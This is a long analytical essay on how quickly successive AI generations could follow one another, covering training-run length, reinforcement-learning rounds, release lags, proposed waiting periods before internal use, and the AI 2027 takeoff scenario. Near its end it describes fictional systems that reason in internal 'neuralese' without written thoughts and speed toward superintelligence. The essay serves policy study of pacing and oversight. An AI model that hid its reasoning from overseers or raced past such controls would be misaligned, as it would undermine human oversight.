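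Epoch AI nevertheless finds a rising trend. Among 38 language models published since 2020, each one of the five largest by training compute when it came out, training time grew 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). If training time had grown at that rate from GPT-4's 95 days, a leading model published in February 2025 would have trained for about six months, twice as long as Grok 3 did. Much of the trend therefore seems to come from the years before GPT-4, and it is a poor guide to the largest runs since then. The data end in July 2025, but Chan and colleagues gave a figure of three months or more in 2026, which suggests little change.

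Timings for reinforcement learning in 2026 come from much smaller models. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports runs of 14 to 50 hours on 16 or 32 chips. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapts existing models to Cantonese, gives 76.4 hours for the main reinforcement-learning stage of a model with 30 billion weights. These timings are weak evidence of how long the stage lasts at a frontier company. Reinforcement learning can take much longer. OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game this way, trained for 296 days according to Epoch's data, longer than any language model in that dataset.

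### The case for stopping

One reason to limit the length of a training run, even if more computation makes a better model, is that chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a rival that starts later may overtake a run that started early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this effect to derive a formula for the best length of a run.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by date T. It chooses a start date S, buys its chips on that day, and uses them until the deadline. A later start buys more computing power per dollar but leaves less time to use it. If the power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a yearly rate g, the total computation per dollar by the deadline is

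F(S) = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S),

where H₀ is what a dollar bought at time zero. Differentiating with respect to the start date gives

dF/dS = H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1].

The bracket is positive as long as the remaining time, T − S, is longer than 1/g, so the developer gains by waiting. Once the remaining time is shorter than 1/g, each further day of waiting loses more than it gains. The best length is therefore

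L = 1/g.

If the end date is fixed, starting a 100-day training run a day later cuts its training time by 1%. Waiting is worthwhile only if a day of research progress improves the model more than that lost training would have.

The rate g is logarithmic, so a threefold improvement each year counts as ln 3, or about 1.1. Logarithmic rates can be added, so the formula includes better algorithms as a second term alongside better chips. Sevilla and colleagues used a rate of 0.281 for chips, based on an estimate that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For algorithms, they used a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That estimate came from image recognition, and they suspected it was too low for some kinds of progress.

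| Assumed progress | g per year | Best length, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, at the 2022 estimate | 0.281 | 3.55 years |
| Same chips, algorithms 1.7 times better a year | 0.82 | about 15 months |
| Same chips, algorithms 3 times better a year | 1.38 | about 9 months |
| Chips 1.49 times better a year, algorithms doubling every 4.5 months | 2.25 | about 5 months |
| Illustration: 2022 chips, software progress ten times the threefold rate | 11.3 | about 1 month |

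Epoch AI's version of the third case assumes slightly faster chip progress and gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch AI expected the trend in training times to reach that limit around May 2027. The fourth row combines the chip trend from the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* with the software estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

The last row only illustrates the formula. It uses a logarithmic rate of about 11, ten times that of a threefold yearly gain, which would make algorithms roughly 59,000 times as efficient in a year. If software progressed that fast, a nine-month run would be far out of date before it finished. A developer would do better with runs of about a month, even though each would use less computation.

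A developer that expects a bigger budget next year has another reason to delay starting a run. Sevilla and colleagues find that this cuts the best run length from 3.55 years, when only chips improve, to about nine months. If the developer can add new chips during the run, it no longer has to wait for the money, and the best length returns to 3.55 years. New algorithms are harder to add because the developer largely settles the training recipe at the start. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case with growing budgets, replaceable chips and improving algorithms, and found a best length of 10.2 months using the original growth rates.

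### Whether developers behave this way

There are good reasons to doubt the formula's assumption that developers want the most computation per dollar by a deadline. Critics who compared the theory with 95 past runs found that the average run used chips about two and a half years old, which is unexpected if developers time runs to get the best hardware. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't give a developer better ones. And a company still owns its chips after the run, so it loses less by buying them early than the formula implies.

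Epoch's collection of training times allows a partial test of the limits in *The longest training run*. The longest language model run in the collection, Falcon-180B's, took 180 days, less than the strictest limit of 6.5 months. OpenAI Five trained for 296 days, which exceeds the 6.5-month and nine-month limits but not the 10.2-month one. The theory therefore holds up as a rough ceiling, but the support is weak because runs of about three months would fit almost any theory that allows up to nine.

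The theory is worse at explaining why run lengths change. The largest runs became about six times as long between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If developers had been following the formula, the combined rate of progress in chips and algorithms would have had to fall to a sixth of its earlier value, but no such fall occurred. Sevilla and colleagues partly defend the theory by arguing that the formula can matter even if developers don't plan around it. When many companies start runs at different times, the one whose run is closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most computation. This explains why very long runs should lose out, but not why the winners stop at three months. A developer probably gives more thought to what another month of training would add, and how many customers it would lose by releasing late, than to the formula.

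The objections have less force when AI does the research, because they are mostly about chips. If software improves at ten times the threefold rate, leaving chips out of the calculation changes the best length only from 32 days to 33. A company also has its own new algorithms as soon as it finds them, without waiting for a supplier's next product. The assumption that new methods cannot be added to a run already under way is more doubtful in that case. If half of the software gains could be added mid-run, the best length would be about six and a half weeks instead of one month.

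Sevilla and colleagues also exclude developers that rent a small share of a large supply of chips. Such developers should wait until just before the deadline and then train briefly on a huge number of chips. A company that owns far more chips than one run needs can do much the same, because it can give one run more chips for less time. How short the run can be then depends on how well the work can be split across chips.

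### How far more chips can shorten a run

In theory, current runs could be far shorter than three months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would take about 26 days at the rate Grok 3's training achieved. Grok 3 reportedly trained on about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole centre trained one model as efficiently as Grok 3's chips did, the same run would take less than two days.

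However, developers also use their chips to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Giving every chip to a single run would stop that work. The run would also be less efficient, because some training steps have to happen in order.

The most important of these steps is the weight update. Chips can share the work on one batch of text, but the next batch has to wait until the weights have changed. The obvious remedy is to use larger batches and make fewer updates. This works well up to a point called the critical batch size, beyond which more text barely improves each update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give a standard approximation for the improvement from one update:

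improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size).

At the critical batch size, each update makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so the run needs a quarter fewer updates but twice as many chips to process each batch in the same time. A batch ten times the critical size needs 45% fewer updates, and no batch size could reduce them by more than half.

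Larger training runs can use larger batches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows only with the sixth root of training compute. A million times more compute would then support batches ten times as large. They also cite a more optimistic estimate, close to the cube root, which would allow batches about a hundred times as large.

Developers can get more from large batches by introducing them gradually. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of OLMo, a family of open models. The critical size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. When batches started small and grew as the critical size rose, the smaller of the two models tested, with a billion weights, reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates.

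Large batches can also make the final model worse if a shortage of fresh text forces the developer to train on the same text many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on a billion tokens. Its lowest loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 passages and 3.124 with batches of 512, probably because the random variation between small batches helps stop the model memorising the text. A large batch on 64 chips gave the best result under a short deadline, but with four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips did better than the large batch on 64.

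Min extends these results to a model with 70 billion weights and ten trillion tokens of text. The near-best recipe would need about 340 million updates of 2.1 seconds each. The run would take 22.6 years but occupy only 6,144 chips, so a company could have plenty of chips and not nearly enough time. Min calls this an extreme extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments was almost fifty times smaller.

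Another way to save time is to keep the batch the same and divide each update's calculations among more chips. Min projects that eight times as many chips would train the small model 2.7 times as fast and the large one 3.75 times as fast. Dividing the large model's work further would save no more time.

Communication between chips causes part of this loss. A network processes text in layers, and each layer uses the results of the one before. If a developer spreads the work over more chips, each chip has less to calculate but still has to exchange results with the others. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a message between servers takes about 0.001 milliseconds, and combining results inside an eight-chip server takes about 0.01 milliseconds. These delays hardly mattered in 2024, when a single large calculation on one chip typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds.

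Communication delays would matter in much larger or much faster runs. For a three-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that moving data begins to waste a significant share of the chips' capacity above 10²⁸ operations. Above 10³¹, the delays alone would take more than three months, however many chips were used. On their assumptions, the number of updates grows with roughly the cube root of training compute, and the number of layers grows more slowly still. A rough extrapolation suggests that the minimum duration set by these delays is less than a day for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The delays therefore don't explain why today's runs last three months, although a developer that tried to finish in a day or two would waste a great deal of its computing power.

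Breakdowns also make it harder to shorten a run by using more chips. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, the run could not go more than a day or two without stopping for people to find and fix faults. At the same failure rate per server, a cluster ten times as large would stop every few hours. Using ten times the chips for a tenth of the time would produce about the same number of breakdowns, but each would hold up ten times as many chips, and an hour's repair would take up a ten times larger share of the run. Automatic repair and saving the weights often reduce the loss, and they become more useful as runs get shorter.

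### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of reinforcement learning into the number of attempts per problem, the number of problems in a batch and the number of rounds. A developer can spread the attempts within a round over many chips, but can start a new round only after using the scores from the last one to update the weights.

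In the main reinforcement-learning stage in *CantoneseLLM v2*, for example, a typical round for the larger model took about 15 minutes, and producing the attempts took 87% of that. The average attempt was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and those few accounted for most of the time. More chips would not have helped much, because the model has to produce the tokens in each attempt in order.

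If every round waits for its slowest attempt, the stage lasts at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of that attempt. The columns below take their numbers of rounds from real projects. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained a research agent in 25 rounds of 512 attempts each, *Beyond Reward Engineering* used up to 100 rounds, and *CantoneseLLM v2* used 300 for its larger model.

| Slowest attempt in each round | 25 rounds | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |
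|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 hours | 25 hours | 3 days |
| 8 hours | 8 days | 33 days | 100 days |
| 1 week | 6 months | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |

The left-hand column shows how long the AI takes, and it may finish in an hour what takes a person a week. Even so, teaching agents to carry out whole research projects could make this stage longer than pretraining. Developers can shorten it by updating the weights before the slowest attempts finish, although the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. They can also use fewer rounds with more attempts in each, and Cheng and colleagues find that larger compute budgets favour more parallel attempts per problem.

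Developers can also divide the training by subject. The newsletter Interconnects describes a 2026 pattern in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. The specialists can train at the same time, so the stage lasts about as long as training the slowest specialist plus the merging.

Long tasks also teach the model less per token. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an attempt can exceed a million tokens and still yield less than one bit of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the pass-or-fail mark carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every attempt fails.

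For these reasons, some people expected progress to slow once developers relied on reinforcement learning. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, for the best explanation of why it had not. He added that developers had already enormously increased the compute used for reinforcement learning between GPT-4 and o3, and could not quickly do so again. Yet Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for earlier kinds of model.

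A model can get better at very long tasks without practising on them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows how small gains in accuracy at each step compound over a long task. If any wrong step makes the task fail, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. Training on short tasks can therefore double the length of task a model can handle, provided the skill carries over to longer tasks and mistakes are what limit the model.

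In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that developers also waste less computation than they used to. He repeats a story that an early attempt at training GPT-4 added up many small numbers with too little precision, which can ruin the result. Fixing such a mistake could help more than adding many chips, though he has no figures for how often such mistakes occur. He also thinks that some apparent gains in intelligence are really gains in persistence or familiarity with tools, which may need much less training.

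*Why is AI still scaling?* attributes more of the continued rise in capability to better pretraining, better data and better products built around the models. All of these explanations could be partly right, but none of them shows whether the reinforcement-learning stage at frontier companies became longer. A company could have spent more weeks on that stage and still released models quickly by working on several at once.

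### What starting from an existing model saves

A developer that builds on a network it has already pretrained can skip the three-month run and many of the experiments needed to design it. The remaining work can be small. *CantoneseLLM v2* started from existing models and used 327 chip-hours (hours of work by one chip) for everything except the final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage took another 2,472 chip-hours, including 775 on failed attempts.

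The proportions are very different if the developer also trains the model on a lot of new text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 chip-hours for a model of Indian languages built on an existing network. About 35,000 went to further pretraining, much of it on 974 billion tokens of text, and only 763 to reinforcement learning. The total excludes tests and discarded runs. If the work divided perfectly among 1,000 chips, it would take a little over two days.

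Frontier companies sometimes build a new model on an existing pretrained network instead of pretraining a new one. According to *Why is AI still scaling?*, OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the advances in Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came from newly pretrained networks. The essay argues that pretraining limits what a model can do and that reinforcement learning only helps the model reach that limit. If so, a company can skip pretraining for a few generations at most. Larsen and colleagues think post-training on today's networks could produce a superhuman AI researcher, which implies a much higher limit. In that case, a company might go through several generations without another long pretraining run, and each one's training time would depend mainly on how many rounds of reinforcement learning it needed and how long the practice tasks were.

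## How long a finished model waits before it is used or released

A trained model contributes nothing to the next generation until researchers start using it. They usually get it before the public does, so the release lag has two parts. The internal lag runs from the end of training to the model's first use in the company's own research, and the public lag runs from then until customers can use the model.

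Only the internal lag is part of the loop in which AI builds AI. Suppose the invented company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in April and puts it on sale in December. The model starts helping to build its successor in April, and selling it earlier would not speed up the successor's development. If the loop is short, the company could build several generations between public releases.

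The public lag can still affect the loop indirectly. Holding a model back delays income that could buy chips, but it also frees chips that researchers could use for experiments, so it could either slow the next generation or speed it up. The public lag matters much more to a rival company, which can't use the model to write its own research code, or train its own models to imitate the answers, until the model is on sale. A chain of generations that passes from one company to another therefore includes both lags.

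### Cases with dates

Developers always disclose release dates, sometimes disclose when their staff began using a model, and rarely disclose when training ended. GPT-4 is an early exception. OpenAI said its training ended in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. "Training" here evidently meant pretraining, because OpenAI spent much of the gap adjusting the model's behaviour. At launch, the company said its staff were already using GPT-4 for programming and other work, but did not say when they had started. The release date is also ambiguous, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since February.

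OpenAI showed test results for its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The released version differed from the one tested in December, so part of that time went into further training rather than waiting.

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to showing both lags. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (a developer's report on its tests), staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. The public lag was therefore at least six weeks, and the internal lag for that early version may have been as short as a day.

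| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap | Basis for the earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months | disclosed, probably for pretraining only |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, results shown | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | disclosed, for an earlier version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, staff use | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only | 42 days | disclosed, for an early version |
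| Unnamed Anthropic model | August 2026 | none by early December 2026 | at least 3 months | inferred from a published chart |

The unnamed model is the oldest of the three unreleased ones that 机器之心 identified in Anthropic's charts. The charts do not show whether Anthropic's researchers used it to develop later models.

Models trained at the same time can also be released weeks apart. Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 entered post-training in the same batch. Anthropic released them in that order, in September, in October and on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Fable 5.2, the strongest of the three, came out roughly six to ten weeks after Opus 5.5. It may have needed longer post-training or more testing, or Anthropic may have preferred to space out its launches.

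### What fills the time

Safety testing takes up much of the wait, and the time developers allow for it has varied widely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing.

Developers can save time by testing checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved during training, but some tests are hard to shorten. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long tasks, in large groups of agents or in models that build up memories. Testing how an agent behaves over a week-long task takes at least a week, and longer if the developer fixes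 a fault and repeats the test.

Tests may also show that a model's safeguards are not ready. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes both passages, which include no model names or dates.

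A new model can help develop its successor before full internal deployment if the few people with access include those designing the successor, though it would contribute less than if the whole research staff used it.

Outside testing may add to the wait, although the arrangements for it are changing. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them access similar to that of employees. Evaluators who already work inside the company should be able to start testing before a model is finished.

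Companies seldom explain the commercial reasons for a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in the summer of 2026. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) considered several possible motives in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* The companies might have been short of chips, wanted to limit spending before going public, or been alarmed by what their models could do. A chip shortage would probably delay a public release more than internal use, because a company can give a model to a few hundred researchers long before it can serve millions of customers.

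### Government review before release

Siegler also mentioned a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. It grew out of an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before releasing it, as *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported in June. Participation is voluntary, and *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block launches.

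The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not check its terms (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but none of these is a waiting period.

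The review in the June order could therefore lengthen the public lag by up to 30 days, though it might add nothing if the company does its own final tests in the same month. It need not affect the generation time, because the order concerns release and the company's researchers can use the model while the government examines it.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei's essay does deal with the internal lag. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible law on frontier AI and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The measures that involve a delay apply to different stages:

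| Measure | What it delays | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for Anthropic's next pretraining run | the start of training | at least six weeks, once |
| Restricted internal use of one frontier model | the internal lag | not disclosed |
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | the public lag | until the misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | use in capabilities research | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier |
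| Proposed legal waiting period | use in capabilities research | perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |

Press coverage sometimes confused these. Johnson's article, for example, treats the six weeks as a delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model, but they apply to a model the company has not yet begun to pretrain.

Anthropic postponed that run from November to January to gain time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security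 issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He added that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A company that waits six weeks could therefore lose a large part of its lead. The effect on a six-month generation time is smaller, because the delay adds about a quarter and happens only once.

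The effect on AI capabilities could be smaller still. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that the later start will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he considers this slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027. But Amodei expects continued small-scale research to recover only "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Both could be right, because the new model might come out several weeks late while dangerous capabilities arrive almost on time, perhaps through further post-training of the company's existing models.

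A waiting period would recur with every new frontier model. For 14 days after training one, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

Anthropic's pledge covers only its own capabilities research. If it sold a new model during the 14 days, other companies could use the model to improve theirs. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes lags that apply only inside the company from "uniform" lags, which also delay external use. A uniform lag would slow feedback loops in which one company's models help improve another's.

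### What a wait adds to the interval

If a company would otherwise put each model to work the day its training ended, the wait adds its full length to the generation time. Counting six months as 180 days and one month as 30:

| Generation time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (8% longer) | 240 days (33% longer) | 270 days (50% longer) |
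| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 days (three times as long) | 120 days (four times as long) |

If each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes little difference. If each takes one month, the same wait cuts the number of generations from about twelve a year to eight, and a 90-day wait cuts it to three. The wait also sets a minimum time per generation that faster research cannot reduce. Amodei compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Even if all the other stages took no time, a 14-day wait for each successive model would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

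If a company already tests its models before using them, a required wait adds only the time by which it exceeds the company's existing lag, or nothing if that lag is longer. The invented company spends three months testing each model and moving its researchers over, so none of the three waits would slow it down. With a 24-hour review like the one for Mythos Preview, a 14-day wait would add 13 days. The delay could also be longer than the wait if a model cleared two weeks late just misses the date when the company fixes its next design.

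The effect of a waiting period depends on which models it covers. Amodei's proposal applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might give its researchers a series of new models, each too small an improvement to require a wait. annawang's version would close that gap by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would add up until the model family was covered. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The required wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90.

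Under that scheme, the developer could keep training a checkpoint while it waited. annawang decided against pausing training as well, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate during a pause, and the developer could use them all at once when training resumed. The drawback of continuing to train is that a much stronger version may be nearly ready after a long wait, which makes the next step larger.

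### Whether the waits are long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. He considers even that estimate generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits and because fewer than six generations may be enough to reach that point. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

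Eighty-four days of waiting would add proportionally more time if generations were short. If each of six generations took six months, the waits would add 8% to a total of three years. If each took one month, the waits would add 47% to a total of about half a year. Eighty-four days is still little time to solve a hard safety problem, but in the one-month case it would give people almost 50% more time to notice one.

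The assumption that research stops during a wait is also wrong, as Häggström recognises. Researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs them

W × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. With s at 1.5, for example, the old model needs 60 days for work that the new one would finish in 40, so a 60-day wait loses 20 days. Six such waits lose 120 days, although they add 360 days to the chain of generations. Six 14-day waits lose 28 days.

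Simulations give similar totals. For *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI takeoff, the period of rapid progress after AI starts to automate research. In their simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. They give the same reason, that research continues with a deployed model only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped in his September essay that pacing might provide "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not.

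Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by a median of about two months and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland's figures broadly agree with Gould and Bostock's but give them little independent support, because both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also describes the assumption that every improvement would have to wait as generous, so a law that covered only larger improvements would probably cause less delay.

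Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and "a first small step", and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Lifland partly agrees, describing the 14-day trial as "non-negligible" and useful practice for longer waits. Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait of 60 or 90 days on its own. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals could lose its lead by waiting that long with each model if they did not wait too, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law to impose the longer wait on everyone.

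According to annawang, the AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, in which companies would do AI research only with AI systems trained at least nine months earlier. If the full nine months were added, a six-month generation time would become fifteen months and a one-month generation time would become ten. elifland and romeo think that limiting the share of computing power spent on capabilities research would work about as well as a lag, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the limit would slow research immediately and the lag would have more effect in the long term.

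## Generation intervals in scenario forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which suggested the nine-month wait, has also described in detail how quickly AI systems might follow one another without such a wait. In its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of systems named Agent-0 to Agent-5. From Agent-1 onwards, each system does much of the research behind the next. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals, AI is far better than the best people at every mental task by December 2027.

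### The Agent series

AI 2027 gives an "AI R&D progress multiplier" for each stage of its story. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. This multiplier compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI, whereas a pace multiplier compares progress with an earlier rate. The R&D multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of normal AI progress. When the multiplier reaches ten in June 2027, overall AI progress is therefore only about five times as fast.

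| System | First appearance or internal use | Gap from predecessor | Multiplier | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | on public release by late 2025 | – | none given | OpenBrain's latest public model at that point |
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | not given | 1.5 in early 2026, later 2 | specially trained to help with AI research |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | about 13 months | 3 | almost continuous training; nearly matches top experts at running experiments |
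| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 2 months | 4 at first, 10 by June, 25 by August | reasons without writing its thoughts down; better at coding than any person |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 6 months | about 50 | much more post-training; better at AI research than any person |
| Agent-5 | still in design in September 2027 | perhaps 2 to 3 months | 250 to 2,000 | a very different architecture |

The last row is partly an inference. In the racing ending, AI becomes vastly better than the best human researchers in November and superintelligent in December. Agent-5 is the system after Agent-4, so it presumably reaches one or both of those levels.

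The later gaps are much shorter than the 13 months before Agent-2, but they do not shrink steadily. Agent-4 takes three times as long to arrive as Agent-3 did, though it is also a much bigger step. If the multiplier grows exponentially between the stated values, the work between Agent-2 and Agent-3 equals about seven months of algorithmic research done without AI, while the work between Agent-3 and Agent-4 equals more than seven years. OpenBrain uses most of its extra speed to make Agent-4 a larger improvement rather than finish it sooner.

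The gaps can be so short mainly because training is continuous. OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2. Copies of the model produce practice data, and every day the company updates the weights using data from the previous day's version. By Ord's definition, the generation time for this loop could be a single day, because Agent-2 helps make its own replacement. The new names mark breakthroughs rather than daily updates. Agent-3 gets its name when OpenBrain adds two discoveries. One, "neuralese", lets the model reason in its internal numbers without turning each thought into text. The other is a training cycle in which the model uses extra computation to reach better answers than it would normally give, then learns to produce answers of that quality directly.

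AI 2027 describes a possible training run with a thousand times GPT-4's computation, which OpenBrain's new data centres could complete in 150 days. A run of that length fits into the 13 months before Agent-2, but not into the two months before Agent-3. Two months is also very little time to introduce a change like neuralese, which alters how information flows through the network, unless developers can add it to an already trained model. By June 2027 computing power is the bottleneck, and OpenBrain switches from starting giant training runs to near-continuous reinforcement learning. Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3, so it would not count as a new generation if generations were defined by pretraining runs.

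Customers would see little of this acceleration. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, the cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 and Agent-3-mini in July 2027, roughly eight or nine months apart. It keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for its own use. In a footnote, AI 2027 says it expects more frequent releases in practice and leaves out the minor ones for brevity.

### Which dates the authors calculated

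In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the gaps between four milestones rather than between named systems. A superhuman coder does the best human programmer's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the same for all of AI research. This version of the definition also requires SARs to work 30 times as fast as the best human researchers and to be 30 times as numerous as the company's staff. The group's later definition has neither requirement. The last two milestones are a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher, and artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best people at everything.

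For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They then shortened that time by the multiplier, which rises as the gap closes. If it rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ and the human-only time is H, then

gap = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁).

Their median estimates give these results, which closely match their simulations:

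| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calculated gap | Median date for reaching the second milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 3.5 years | 5 to 25 | 4.2 months | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | April 2028 | December 2027 |

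The gaps shorten because the multiplier grows faster than the work gets harder. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after the SAR arrived, the second gap would last about nine months and the third nearly four years.

Most of these inputs are judgments. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways of estimating the SAR's multiplier. Multiplying separate speed-ups gave 417, which they thought too high. Two methods based on small surveys of researchers gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. Their 80% range for the human-only time before superintelligence runs from 2.4 to a million years. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress, with medians of about six and a half months for the first gap and a year for the second.

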